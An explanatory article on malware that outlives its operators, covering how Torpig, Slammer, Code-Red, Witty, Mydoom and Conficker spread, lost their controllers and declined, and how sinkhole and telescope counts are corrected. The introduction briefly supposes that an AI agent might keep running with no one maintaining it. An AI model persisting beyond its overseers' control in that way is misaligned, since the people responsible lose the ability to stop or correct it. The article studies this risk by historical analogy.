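# Orphaned malware: infections that outlast their authors, and what they suggest about abandoned AI agents

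## What an orphaned infection is and how it is counted

An orphaned infection is malware that still runs or spreads although the people who wrote or operated it no longer maintain or command it. This is possible because malware runs on computers that other people own and pay for. Once installed, a copy can keep starting up with the machine whether or not its author is still around. Police and prosecutors from about thirty countries took down the criminal network Avalanche on 30 November 2016. Nearly a decade later, NCSC Ireland's *Sinkhole HTTP Events Report*, a guide from the Irish government's cyber security centre, still lists Avalanche among the infections that the centre warns network owners about. An outbreak's residual population is the set of infected machines that remain after it has peaked and its operators have gone. Residual populations are also the closest real precedent for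 a newer worry, that an AI agent (a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools) might keep running with no one maintaining it.

### The basic terms

Malware is any program that someone covertly places on a computer to steal from it, damage it or take control of it. Torpig, which collected bank passwords from Windows machines in the late 2000s, is a typical case. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a person directing each step. Code-Red, for example, infected about 359,000 computers in under 14 hours in July 2001. A file infector, such as Expiro, is a virus that attaches itself to other programs, so a user who opens one of those programs also starts the virus. These categories overlap, and NIST, the US standards agency, warned in its 2013 guide to malware incidents that many or most specimens at the time combined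 several methods.

Much malware can also receive commands from an operator, and the machines it infects form a botnet. Necurs, a botnet that mostly sent spam, could draw on more than nine million computers at its height. Infected machines get their commands by contacting a control server. Torpig machines contacted theirs every twenty minutes and uploaded whatever they had stolen since the last time.

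The remaining terms concern stopping malware. A patch is a software update that closes the flaw through which malware gets in. Microsoft published the patch for Code-Red's flaw sixteen days before the worm appeared, but hundreds of thousands of machines still lacked it. Cleaning a machine does not patch it. Restarting a machine removed Code-Red, which was stored only in memory, but an unpatched machine could be reinfected as soon as it was back online. A sinkhole is a server that defenders run at an address infected machines contact, so that they can count or isolate those machines. The German government set one up in December 2024 for BADBOX, malware that came preinstalled on Android devices. A kill switch is a condition or command that makes malware stop. CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw as Code-Red, had a built-in shutdown date of 1 October 2001.

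### Three things "still alive" can mean

When people say that an old worm is still alive, they may mean that machines remain infected, that copies still reach new machines, or that infected machines would still carry out commands sent through a control channel. It is more common than one might expect for only some of these to be true.

Torpig shows how machines can stay infected when the malware no longer spreads and nobody controls it. Torpig did not copy itself to other machines. Victims caught it from hacked web pages, which fetched an installer from the operators' own servers. Without those servers and the control server, the infected machines would have stayed infected but would not have infected others. Something close to this happened to the spam botnet Mega-D after the security company FireEye cut it off from its control servers. Over the next five days or so, according to eWeek,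 machines at 487,430 internet addresses tried to reach the botnet.

Malware can also remain able to spread when no computer is infected and nobody can issue orders. For example, a worm on a USB stick in a drawer may infect the next machine that reads the stick. A place where copies survive out of reach of cleanup is a reservoir. Other reservoirs include backups and offline machines.

A control channel can still work after owners have cleaned every machine that used to connect to it. The server responds, and the operator still holds the keys. If someone then restored a computer from an infected backup, the operator would regain control of it once it connected.

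More often, the operator loses control of the channel while many machines are still contacting it. *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) describes how researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took over the Torpig botnet. Each infected machine used the date to compute a list of domain names, tried them in order, and accepted the first server whose reply had the right form. The operators had not registered the names for the coming weeks, so the researchers bought them, and from 25 January 2009 the machines reported to the researchers instead. The team could have sent new settings but chose only to acknowledge each message, partly because it could not tell what a change might do to a machine such as a hospital server. Anyone who held the right domain name could therefore command Torpig's machines. Some other botnets check a cryptographic signature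 on each order, so a stranger who acquires the address can count the machines but not command them.

### How malware loses its operator

Authors may simply lose interest. This is the hardest route to document, because the only evidence is that the operators have stopped acting, and they may have stopped for other reasons. Stone-Gross and colleagues controlled the Torpig botnet for ten days before its operators took it back, and never learned why the operators waited. An observer on day nine could reasonably have concluded that they had given up. On 4 February the operators used Mebroot, a separate program on the same machines, to install a new version of Torpig with a different list of domain names, which ended the researchers' access.

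That episode also shows that a loss of control can be temporary. The operators could regain control because they had a second channel, Mebroot, that the researchers did not hold. Without it, they would have had to outbid or outwait whoever owned the domain names.

Arrests and seizures tend to be more final. In the Avalanche operation, the authorities seized 39 servers and blocked or sinkholed more than 800,000 domains. Such an operation removes the people running the malware and their channel for controlling it, but does not by itself remove the malware from infected computers, which is why sinkhole operators keep sending reports to national agencies long afterwards.

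The most ordinary way for an infection to be orphaned is for its server or domain to lapse. Operators rent domain names by the year, for about $5 to $10 at 2009 prices, and when they stop paying, anyone can register the name. Torpig's owners were more exposed to this because its main domain name changed every week, so someone had to keep buying the next one.

Some malware is orphaned from the moment of its release because it never has an operator. Code-Red followed a schedule in its own code. It spread from the 1st to the 19th of each month, attacked a White House web address from the 20th to the 28th, and then lay dormant.

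### Growth and decline

An infection's reproduction number is the average number of new infections that one infected machine causes before it is cleaned or goes out of use. The infection grows when this number is above one, because it more than replaces the machines it loses, and fades when the number is below one. For example, if 100 infected machines cause 150 new infections, and those cause 225, the reproduction number is 1.5. If the 100 machines cause only 50, and those cause 25, it is 0.5.

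The number depends on both the code and how many vulnerable machines are left to find. When Code-Red resumed spreading on 1 August 2001, it infected more than 20,000 new addresses an hour for several hours, then slowed because nearly every vulnerable machine already had it.

The speed of a decline depends on the cleanup rate, which is the share of infected machines that stop being infected in a given period for any reason, including an owner throwing the computer away. The reproduction number does not give this speed. Torpig's reproduction number was zero, since infected machines did not infect others. If its operators had vanished, the number of infected machines could only have fallen, but the fall would have taken years if owners had kept their machines that long without cleaning them. An infection's age is therefore weak evidence that it is still spreading.

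### Addresses are not machines

Most published figures for infected machines are counts of internet addresses, the numbers that networks use to deliver traffic. Internet providers often change a customer's address from time to time. In offices and homes, many machines commonly share a single public address through a router.

The number of unique addresses a sinkhole records can be much higher or lower than the number of infected machines. Suppose 100 infected machines each get a new address every midnight. A sinkhole that counts unique addresses for seven days, midnight to midnight, can record up to 700. If the same 100 machines, with the same infection, were behind one office router with a fixed address, the sinkhole would record one.

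Counting IP addresses can both overcount and undercount the infected machines in a single botnet. Torpig is unusually informative because each infected machine sent an identifier derived mainly from its hard disk, which let Stone-Gross and colleagues count both machines and addresses. Over ten days they saw 182,800 machines and 1,247,642 addresses, almost seven addresses per machine, and one machine used 694. But 9,336 machines on private networks shared 2,753 addresses. Counting addresses also changed the ranking of countries. Italy had the most addresses, about 383,000 to the United States' 158,000, but the United States had the most machines, 54,627 to Italy's 46,508.

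Counting addresses gives a better estimate of the number of machines over a short period. Torpig machines checked in every twenty minutes, faster than most providers changed addresses, so the number of addresses in any one hour was within about 1.3% of the number of machines. Over a day the gap was 36.5%. But an hourly count measures only the live population, the machines in contact at the same time, which for Torpig had a median of about 49,000. The footprint, meaning every machine seen over the whole period, was nearly four times that, because people switch their computers off. Moore, Shannon and claffy (2002), in *Code-Red*, found a similar spread, with two million addresses in two weeks but only 143,000 active in the busiest ten minutes.

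A long count can be corrected if one knows how long addresses last. Böck, Levin and colleagues (2023) do this separately for each provider's network in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*. If an address lasts for a time d and the count runs for a time T, they multiply the number of addresses by d/(d + T), averaged over the address lifetimes seen on that network. For one-day addresses and a seven-day count, the factor is 1/8 rather than 1/7 because a count that starts at a random moment catches a partly used address at each end. If the count in the invented example had started at noon, it would have found up to 800 addresses, and an eighth of 800 is the correct 100. On 28-day records of two real botnets, Hajime and Mirai, Böck and colleagues report that their estimates were 51.6% and 69.1% more accurate than those of the best earlier technique. The method does not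 correct for shared routers, which make a count too low rather than too high.

### What each kind of count detects

A sinkhole detects machines that still try to reach a control server, so its logs are mainly evidence of continued infection and reveal little about spread. It misses machines that are offline and, according to Help Net Security's *The difficulties in sizing up botnets*, infected machines that some internet providers divert to their own sinkholes. The logs can also include security researchers and web crawlers, according to Shadowserver, a non-profit that runs sinkholes and shares the results. Stone-Gross and colleagues removed 114 such visitors from their Torpig total. That hardly mattered among 182,800, but it could matter a good deal when only a few hundred machines remain in an old infection.

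Counting scans that reach unused addresses comes closer to measuring spread. Researchers monitor a large block of addresses with few or no real computers on it, known as a network telescope. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to contact those addresses, so an incoming connection probably comes from a program searching at random for victims. A telescope can't detect malware that spreads by USB stick, and it picks up little traffic from a worm that mostly scans addresses near the infected machine's own. CodeRedII sent only one probe in eight to a fully random address, and Moore and colleagues saw no change in traffic when it began to spread, partly because it was infecting the same machines as Code-Red.

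Sinkholes and telescopes can record very different sets of addresses for the same worm on the same day. Aben (2009), in *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope*, compared the two for Conficker on 25 January 2009. The sinkhole recorded 1.51 million addresses and the telescope 1.27 million, but only 580,722 appeared in both. Some of the addresses the telescope recorded probably belonged to machines running other scanning programs, and firewalls or lost traffic would have hidden some infected machines from one instrument or the other. Aben inferred that a significant number of infected machines may have been missed by both.

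Antivirus companies publish a third kind of figure, the number of attempts their products blocked. These blocks are decent evidence that copies of the malware are still circulating, but they are a poor measure of how many machines are infected. The protected machine that reports a block is usually not infected, and one infected computer on an office network may try its neighbours thousands of times. Data from honeypots, which are decoy machines set out to attract attacks, present the same difficulty, so Shadowserver's *Dashboard overview* lets users choose between the number of attacking addresses and the number of attempts.

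Detections also depend on the size and make-up of the customer base. If a company with one million customers blocks 1,000 copies of a worm in a month, and a year later has two million customers and blocks 2,000 in a month, the rate per customer is unchanged and the worm may be no more common. A new contract in a country where the worm is common could raise the count even while the infection declines everywhere. Only a rate per protected machine, in a customer base of similar make-up, can show whether the worm has become more common.

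None of these counts shows whether infected machines would still carry out commands sent through the control channel. To find out, someone has to control the address the machines contact, and sometimes have the cryptographic keys as well.

Publishers of botnet figures also have reasons to prefer large ones. Plohmann, Gerhards-Padilla and Leder (2011), in *Botnets*, a report for the European Union's cyber security agency, pointed out that media attention and funding follow the size of the reported threat; figures at the time ran as high as 30 million machines for one botnet, Bredolab. They advised putting little trust in any number published without its method and time period. The choice of period alone can change a total. Shadowserver at the time published three versions of its count, which included an address for 5, 10 or 30 days after its last activity, and the 30-day version gave the highest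 figure. The working group that tracked Conficker estimated the true number of infections at between 25% and 75% of the count on its own website.

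## Slammer, Code Red, Witty and Mydoom: which early worms survived

The worms of 2001 to 2004 show how much the lifespan of unmaintained malware can vary. Slammer, Code Red and Witty had no operator once released. Mydoom fits less neatly because people released several versions of it, but each copy could spread without their help. Slammer was still probing the internet eight years after its outbreak, while half of the machines infected with Witty were inactive within twelve hours.

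### Slammer

Slammer began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, SQL Server 2000 and the smaller MSDE 2000. Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

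Slammer was 376 bytes long, so it fitted into a single packet, the unit in which networks carry data. A vulnerable server that received the packet ran the code inside and started sending the same packet to random addresses. It did not wait for replies, so the main limit on its speed was its internet connection. Moore and colleagues put the average at about 4,000 packets a second per infected machine during the worm's early growth. Code Red had to wait for its targets to answer and sent about 11 a second.

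Like Code-Red, Slammer existed only in memory, so a restart removed it but left the server open to reinfection. How soon the server caught Slammer again depended on how many other machines were sending packets. Slammer chose among about 4.3 billion possible addresses. At the peak, infected machines together sent 55 million packets a second, enough to hit any given address every 78 seconds on average. Fifty machines sending at the average rate for 2003 would need about six hours, and one machine about twelve days. (A flaw in Slammer's random number generator confined each copy to part of the address range, so a lone copy would never have reached some servers.)

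Malware stored on disk can persist for years without spreading, as Torpig could have done. Slammer, which a restart erases, could do so only on servers that ran for years without one, so its persistence is good evidence that machines kept infecting one another.

Machines infected with Slammer kept sending out the worm for years. Ullrich (2016), in *Take Back Wednesday?*, a post for the SANS Institute's Internet Storm Center, reported that 20,000 to 30,000 addresses a day probed Slammer's port in 2003 and 2004. (A port is a number that tells a computer which program incoming traffic is for.) On 8 March 2011, according to Kaspersky's *The decline and fall of Slammer?* (2011), the worm's packets came from only 711 computers, yet the company's monitoring system had recorded at least 200,000 machines under attack on every day of the preceding months.

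On 9 March the number of machines under attack fell to around 15,000 a day, and by 12 March only 296 computers were sending attack traffic. Shortt (2011), in *Port 1434*, found the same drop in SANS data, from 60,921 reports on 8 March to 1,411 on 11 March.

Nobody has established the cause. The earthquake in Japan struck on 11 March, after the fall had begun, and Japan had accounted for only about 150 of the machines under attack. Microsoft released its monthly patches around the time of the fall, but none of them concerned SQL Server, and Kaspersky pointed out that the machines sending the worm still had a flaw from 2002, so their owners were evidently not installing updates. Two other explanations were suggested without direct evidence. Shortt hoped that a clean-up effort by a SANS colleague the previous October had helped, and one of his readers wondered whether someone had turned a modified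 copy of the worm into a tool that installed the missing patch.

Kaspersky also considered whether a large internet provider had begun to block the worm's traffic. It rejected this because attacks had fallen in mainland China, Russia, Brazil, the United States and Spain, and no known provider operates in all of them. However, Slammer picked its targets at random, so blocking a few busy senders in one country would have reduced attacks in every country. Another of Shortt's readers listed the sources of Slammer traffic seen from one network over the day and a half before the collapse. A single address accounted for 66.5% of it, and ten addresses for 93%. Losing a handful of machines, for whatever reason, could therefore explain most of the fall in traffic, but not why the number of senders more than halved.

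The security company Check Point reported a massive increase in Slammer attack attempts between 28 November and 4 December 2016, against targets in 172 countries. But the number of attempts is a poor guide to the number of infected machines. Writing the same week, Ullrich found only about 50 addresses a day probing Slammer's port. Some belonged to research projects that scan the internet. After he removed several of those from one day's list, 28 addresses remained. None appeared to be online when he checked, and he could not tell whether any had Slammer.

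Check Point's *April's Most Wanted Malware* (2017) put Slammer back among the three most common malware families, with 4% of businesses affected. A very small number of infected machines could produce that figure, because one machine sending 4,000 packets a second sends more than ten billion in a month, or over two for every possible address.

Slammer was gone, or very nearly gone, by 2023. In *Slammer* (2023), an article on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, the network researcher John Kristoff described capturing traffic for several weeks on about 300 systems spread across the internet. They received no Slammer packets, although a single infected machine sending at the 2003 rate would have hit one of the systems about once an hour.

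Copies could still exist on isolated networks or behind filters. Many networks started blocking Slammer's port within an hour of the outbreak. This disrupted little because hardly anything important used the port, and Kristoff found filters still in place twenty years later. The filters came too late to limit the first outbreak, but they would have made it harder for the remaining copies to find new servers.

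### Code-Red

Unlike Slammer, Code-Red followed a monthly schedule and stopped spreading after the 19th. The version that caused the large outbreak appeared on 19 July 2001, so most copies switched to their attack phase that same day. Analysts then disagreed about whether the worm would return in August. One of them, Paul, had run it in a lab and announced that an infected machine would start spreading it again on the 1st. He withdrew that claim in *Correction* (Paul, 2001), because the dormant copy had stayed dormant when he let the date roll over and left the machine running for more than twelve hours.

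Code-Red might have ended there if every clock had been right, but the worm took the date from the machine it was on, and some machines had the wrong date. A server whose clock showed 5 July when the true date was 25 July would have kept looking for victims. A new victim with a correct clock would not have passed the worm on, because its copy would have started in the attack phase. A few machines with wrong clocks were enough to carry the worm across the twelve-day gap to 1 August, when new victims with correct clocks would spread it too and the outbreak could grow exponentially again.

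CERT/CC (2001), the incident response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted this restart in an advisory of 26 July. Machines with dormant copies could be infected again, since a machine could hold several copies. Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses by the end of 1 August, compared with 359,000 in the first outbreak. The software company GRC argued at the time that even one server with the wrong date could keep Code Red alive, and that nobody could switch it off from outside because it had no control server.

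Patching probably explains the lower total in August. Moore and colleagues tested a random 10,000 of the originally infected addresses every day and found that owners patched slowly until the worm returned. In the last week of July, the number of patched machines rose by an average of 1.5% a day. After 1 August, the patched share climbed from 32% to 64%. By 14 August, owners had patched about 60% of the machines in the United States but only 13% of those in China.

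Code Red was still returning every month after October 2001, stronger each time. This may be because Windows 2000 Server installed Microsoft's web server by default, so people kept connecting new vulnerable machines, often without knowing they were running a web server.

### Witty

Witty appeared on the evening of 19 March 2004, Pacific time, one day after the flaw it exploited in Internet Security Systems' firewall products became public. Like Slammer, it arrived in a single packet and sent copies to random addresses as fast as the connection allowed. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) estimated that the worm infected at most 12,000 machines. The outbreak peaked after about 45 minutes.

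Unlike Slammer, Witty destroyed data on the machines it infected. According to *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005), Witty picked one of eight possible disk numbers at random after every 20,000 packets it sent. If the machine had a disk with that number, the worm overwrote a random block on it. If not, it went straight back to sending packets. Each overwrite covered about 65 kilobytes, so a machine might survive several before the worm hit something essential.

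Witty wrecked its hosts, but it found most of the vulnerable machines before it had done much damage to the typical one. On a machine with one disk, it overwrote data about once every eight cycles, or 160,000 packets. Most infected machines sent between 11 and 60 packets a second, which works out at one overwrite every 45 minutes to four hours.

Even so, half of the infected machines were inactive twelve hours after the release. Shannon and Moore believed the main cause was the worm's damage to disks, although owners were also cleaning machines and networks were filtering the traffic. They could not separate these causes with certainty using their network telescope, because a machine also appears to go silent when its address changes. Restarting a machine also stopped the worm, if the disk could still boot.

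Witty was also running out of new machines to infect. On the first morning, hundreds more vulnerable machines came online as people switched on their computers, but Shannon and Moore saw fewer uninfected ones each morning after that. Witty could not reach all of those, because a mistake in how it generated addresses left out about 10% of the internet.

The total of 12,000 may be too low. Mikko (2004) argued in *Witty once more*, a post on the security company F-Secure's blog, that Witty had corrupted many machines almost at once, before they could send enough packets to be noticed. If so, Witty disabled machines even faster than the telescope data suggest.

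### Mydoom

Mydoom, which also appeared in 2004, spreads by email. When someone opens the attachment, the worm searches the computer for email addresses and sends copies of itself to them. It doesn't need an unpatched flaw, so it can infect a fully updated computer. In 2004, between 16% and 25% of all emails carried it, according to BushidoToken's *MyDoom persists into 2020* (2020).

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, reported in July 2019 that Mydoom was still active. Silicon UK's *Destructive 15-Year-Old Worm Still Infecting New Systems* says the worm accounted for 1% of the malware-carrying emails the team had seen that year. Trojan Killer gives the team's figure for 2015 to 2018 as about 1.1%, so the share had hardly changed in five years. In 2020 BushidoToken noted that Unit 42 was still recording tens of thousands of samples a month and most of the emails came from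 addresses registered in China.

These figures measure emails rather than infected machines. Mydoom tends to change its file from one email to the next, so a single computer can produce thousands of distinct samples. Even so, Unit 42 concluded that enough machines had stayed infected to keep the worm going. Unit 42 researcher Alex Hinchliffe told reporters that it could continue forever as long as people opened the attachments, according to OODA Loop.

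Old computers may matter more than new ones to Mydoom's survival. When Unit 42 ran the worm on Windows XP, it set itself to start whenever the machine did. On Windows 7, it copied itself to the disk but did not set itself to start again. An infected Windows 7 machine would presumably stop sending the worm at the next restart unless its user opened another copy, while an XP machine could keep sending it for years.

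Later evidence is thinner. *Just Because It's Old Doesn't Mean You Throw It Away (Including Malware!)* (Slaughter, 2023) described a recent campaign that used Mydoom. If people were sending the worm on purpose, some of its traffic did not come from orphaned infections. MalwareBazaar, a public malware database, lists 234 samples it identifies as Mydoom, the latest from 28 October 2025. Copies were evidently still turning up, but a submitted sample need not come from a live infection.

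### Damage, end dates and the supply of victims

Witty is the clearest case among these worms of an infection cut short by the damage it did to its hosts. Slammer is a useful but imperfect comparison, because it spread in much the same way but left its hosts' disks alone. Witty had about a sixth as many victims, and they had chosen to run firewall software, so they were probably quicker to install a patch than the owners of forgotten database servers. Damage was probably the main reason Witty's infection ended early, but nobody has measured how long a harmless Witty would have lasted.

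A permanent end date built into a worm can also finish it. CodeRedII was in some ways hardier than Code-Red. It survived restarts, and Moore and colleagues cite a measurement that it sent three times as many probes. Yet CodeRedII shut down on 1 October 2001, while Code-Red continued. A machine with a wrong clock could have kept running CodeRedII past that date, but any copy it passed to a machine with the right date would have stopped for good. CodeRedII could therefore have survived only on machines with wrong clocks, whereas Code-Red needed them only until the start of the next month. An end date stops only the version that contains it. The first version of Mydoom had a scheduled attack that ran from 1 to 12 February 2004, but the Mydoom family lasted many years longer.

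How long a worm survives depends heavily on the supply of vulnerable machines, unless it wrecks its hosts or shuts itself off. Code-Red and Slammer could infect only machines running particular Microsoft software without a particular patch. Slammer's supply must have shrunk as owners replaced database software from 2000. That is a likely reason for its eventual disappearance, though the sudden fall in 2011 suggests that something else happened too. Mydoom relies on people opening attachments, which a patch can't prevent.

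## Conficker: how fast an abandoned botnet shrinks

Conficker is a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of machines within about two months. Its operators lost most of their control over it in 2009 and then stopped using it, but infected machines kept trying to contact them. Defenders logged those attempts for more than five years, which makes Conficker an unusually clear example of how fast an orphaned infection shrinks.

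### How Conficker spread

The first version, Conficker A, used MS08-067, a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. A vulnerable machine would run any code contained in a specially built request, without requiring a password. Microsoft released a patch on 23 October 2008, about a month before the worm appeared, but a third of all machines still lacked it in January 2009.

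Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran report in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* that Conficker A tried internet addresses at random, but a bug in its random number generator limited it to fewer than a quarter of them. One infected machine also put others in the same office at risk, because the worm kept a list of machines it had infected and scanned the addresses around them, according to CAIDA, the research group that runs the UCSD network telescope.

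Conficker B, released on 29 December 2008, added two ways to spread that the patch did not block. It tried more than 240 common passwords on other machines' shared folders, and it copied itself to USB drives. When someone plugged in an infected drive, Windows offered a choice labelled "Open folder to view files" that actually ran the worm. Conficker could also survive on these drives and spread from them later. Porras and colleagues thought the password guessing and USB copying might largely explain why B spread so widely.

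Unlike Slammer and Code-Red, Conficker stored itself on disk and restarted whenever the machine did. It also interfered with the usual means of removal by switching off several antivirus products, blocking access to security companies' websites, and resetting the restore point that an owner might have used to return the machine to an earlier state. It switched off Windows' automatic updates too, which helped infections last because Microsoft distributes its malware removal tool through those updates.

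### How the operators lost it

Each machine infected with Conficker A or B computed a list of 250 domain names a day and tried to contact a server at each one. Torpig did something similar, but Conficker took the date from popular websites such as Google and Yahoo, so a wrong clock on the machine did not lead it to the wrong names. Unlike Torpig, Conficker also ran a downloaded file only if it was signed with the operators' private key, so defenders who bought the names could not use them to remove the worm.

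The operators needed only one working name, so the defenders had to take all of them every day. At first a single company, Support Intelligence, registered about 500 names a day at its own expense. According to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), the company asked for help on 28 January 2009 from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. By 12 February Microsoft had announced a joint effort with domain registries, security companies and academic researchers, which became the Conficker Working Group. Its members registered or blocked the names in advance and directed infected machines to sinkholes.

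The operators responded with Conficker C, which they were able to install on part of the botnet because the defenders made small errors twice in March 2009. From 1 April, C drew on a pool of 50,000 domain names a day across 110 top-level domains (endings such as .com), so the Working Group needed the cooperation of more than a hundred registries. Some would not block names without a court order. C also let infected machines pass signed files directly to one another.

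In April the operators used machines infected with C to install a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. Nearly a million people bought it. After that the botnet went quiet. About a year later, eWeek's *Conficker* quoted one observer who said the gang had "done nothing over the last 12 months", although the botnet still had nearly 6.5 million machines. Police in several countries arrested people connected with the fake antivirus business in 2011.

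Losing the domain names probably does not fully explain why the operators gave up, because anyone with the private key could presumably still have sent an update through Conficker C's direct connections between machines. The operators may have decided that the botnet was too risky to use because police were looking for them and Microsoft was offering a $250,000 reward, but there is no direct evidence of their reasons.

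### Measuring the decline

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how fast the abandoned botnet shrank. Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end of that period. Most sinkhole studies cover only weeks, and most botnets have operators who keep adding machines or changing the code. But Conficker's attackers were gone and the patches were already out, so the later part of the record mainly reflects what the machines' owners and their internet providers did.

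The study covered 62 countries. It began with the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the rest of the European Union, then added 23 countries with many infected machines. Asghari and colleagues dropped India, where internet providers commonly put many customers behind one address, and Malaysia, where the counts swung for months at a time, probably because of national filtering.

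Changing addresses were a severe problem over so long a period. The sinkholes recorded 120 million addresses in 2013 alone. German providers typically changed a customer's address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep one for months, so a weekly count would have made Germany look far worse than it was. Asghari and colleagues used the average number of addresses per hour. An hourly count misses machines that are offline, but this does not affect the rate of decline as long as the share online stays about the same. If a third are online at any time, a fall from 9,000 infected machines to 5,670 appears as a fall from 3,000 to 1,890, and both are falls of 37%.

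The sinkholes sometimes went down, usually for hours but once for several weeks. Each outage looked like a sudden collapse of the botnet followed by a full recovery. To remove these false drops, Asghari and colleagues compared each weekly figure with the median for the surrounding two months and discarded the 10% of figures that were furthest from their medians. They also divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers to compare countries of different sizes.

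They then fitted a curve in two parts to each country:

- before the peak, bots(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))
- from the peak onwards, bots(t) = H·e^(−γ(t − t_P))

The first part is logistic growth. The number of infected machines, bots(t), grows almost exponentially at rate r, then growth slows as the number nears a ceiling K, because few vulnerable machines are left. The number reaches half the ceiling at time t₀. The second part is exponential decay, in which the botnet loses the same percentage every week. H is the height of the peak, t_P is the week of the peak, and γ (gamma) is the weekly rate of decline. The curves fitted closely, with R² (the share of the variation a curve accounts for) between 0.95 and 1 in every country.

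The median γ was 0.009 a week. At that rate, e^(−0.009 × 52), or 63%, of the infections remain after a year, and the half-life is ln 2 / 0.009, or about 77 weeks. In the slow countries γ was around 0.005, which is a fall of 23% a year and a half-life of about 139 weeks. The fastest countries lost more than 50% of their infections a year.

Infections peaked in most countries around the end of 2010. Neither the patches, which were out by early 2009, nor the arrests, which came in mid-2011, explain the timing. Asghari and colleagues concluded that the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. Infections tended to peak earlier in countries where the worm spread faster, which fits this explanation. The decline followed a long plateau. Dark Reading's *Conficker Showdown* reported that the infection count had held at around six million since the summer of 2009, probably in part because cleaned machines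 were being reinfected.

### Why they did not use an epidemic model

Researchers often model worms as epidemics, with machines moving from vulnerable to infected to recovered at set rates. Asghari and colleagues tried several such models. The simplest fitted reasonably well, but it assumes that a recovered machine cannot be infected again, and Conficker kept reinfecting some companies' networks. It also assumes constant rates, which is more plausible for the few weeks of a Slammer outbreak than for six years of Conficker.

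More elaborate models relax these assumptions by adding quantities that nobody can observe directly. Different combinations of values then fit the same data equally well, and in some countries this happened even with the simplest model. This may not matter for predicting an outbreak, but it makes it impossible to tell whether one country cleaned its machines faster than another. The two-part curve avoids this problem because it is only meant to describe the trend, not explain it.

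γ measures how fast the total fell after new infections had replaced some of the machines that owners cleaned or retired. It is therefore not quite the cleanup rate, although the study uses the terms almost interchangeably. If owners clean or retire 3% of infected machines a week and new infections add 2.1%, the total falls by 0.9% a week even though the worm is still spreading, with a reproduction number of 0.7. A botnet that had stopped spreading and lost 0.9% of its machines a week would produce the same curve.

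### What made a difference and what did not

Peak infection rates varied far more between countries than the speed of the decline did. At its peak, Conficker infected about 0.01% of broadband subscribers in some countries and over 1% in others, partly because some countries had more machines running Windows XP and Vista, the main vulnerable versions. Large differences remained after Asghari and colleagues adjusted for this. Software piracy rates and an index of computing and communications development accounted for 78% of the remaining differences, measured on a logarithmic scale.

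Piracy had the stronger association. Among countries with the same level of computing development, those one standard deviation above the average for piracy had peaks 5.5 times as high as those one standard deviation below it. The same comparison for low and high computing development gave a factor of 2.2. One likely reason for the link with piracy is that people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, fearing that an update will disable their copy. Their machines then receive neither the patch nor the removal tool. Still, these are correlations between countries, and piracy may partly reflect other differences, such as income.

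Infections did not fall measurably faster in countries with national anti-botnet centres. Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had centres that collected data on infected machines and passed it to internet providers, which were supposed to notify their customers. Germany's centre also offered free removal tools and a call centre. If the centres had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed between countries with and without them would arise by chance about half the time (p = 0.54). With so few centres to compare, the test could have missed a modest benefit, but it would probably have detected a large one.

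The centres were set up to work with ordinary internet providers, and in most of these countries the majority of infected machines were on those providers' networks, so a focus on the wrong networks does not explain the centres' failure. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands also said that they had passed the Conficker data on. Asghari and colleagues suspected that many providers had not acted on it because the botnet no longer had a working control server and so seemed harmless. Hong Kong offers some support for this. Conficker was the third-largest botnet there in early 2019, but it was not among the nine that HKCERT (2019), the city's computer emergency response centre, named as cleanup targets. Seeming harmless can't fully explain the omission, though, because the list included Avalanche, which the authorities had also taken down.

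Notifying customers did not always work. Two North American providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after cleaning their machines. Licensing rules also prevented the providers from handing out a removal tool, so they had to send people to various websites. Still, both providers had relatively low infection peaks, which the researchers took as a sign that these efforts had helped. The Netherlands may be another partial success. The share of its infected machines on ordinary providers' networks fell from 72% in 2010 to 37% in 2013, and its two largest providers had been running their own notification schemes.

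Machines with Conficker were often exposed to worse malware. Asghari and colleagues compared the Conficker sinkhole logs with those for GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, over six weeks at the end of 2014. Of nearly 1.9 million GameoverZeus addresses, about 284,000, or 15%, also appeared among the 12 million Conficker addresses. Some of the overlap came from different machines that shared an address or had it at different times. Comparing the logs day by day reduced the overlap to 6%, which is still high given how few broadband subscribers had either infection. The shared addresses were only about 2% of the Conficker total, so the overlap does not show that most Conficker machines had GameoverZeus.

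Between January 2011 and June 2013, the botnet shrank more slowly in many countries than the combined market share of Windows XP and Vista did. Asghari and colleagues inferred that people with infected machines were less likely to upgrade than the average user, and suggested that some of the machines might be forgotten embedded systems (computers built into other equipment). New infections among the remaining XP machines could also have slowed the decline.

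### Projecting the decline to 2026

If the decline had continued at the median rate, one million infected machines in September 2014 would have become about 3,600 after twelve years. At the slow countries' rate, about 44,000 would have remained. Both figures come from 1,000,000 × e^(−γ × 624), where γ is the weekly rate of decline and 624 is the number of weeks in twelve years. A small difference in γ produces a twelvefold difference in the result. The slow rate is probably the better guide to the distant future, because countries that clean up slowly account for a growing share of the remaining infections.

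The first later figure that can test this comes from Farsight, the security company that carried the sinkhole data. DomainTools' *Conficker and a Brief Tutorial on Working With SIE Channel 80 Sinkhole* reported over 700,000 infected addresses nearly seven years after the worm appeared, about a year after the study's data ended. About 630,000 would have remained by then at the median rate, and about 770,000 at the slow rate. But Farsight did not say over what period it counted addresses, and it said that traffic from infected machines had largely stopped falling.

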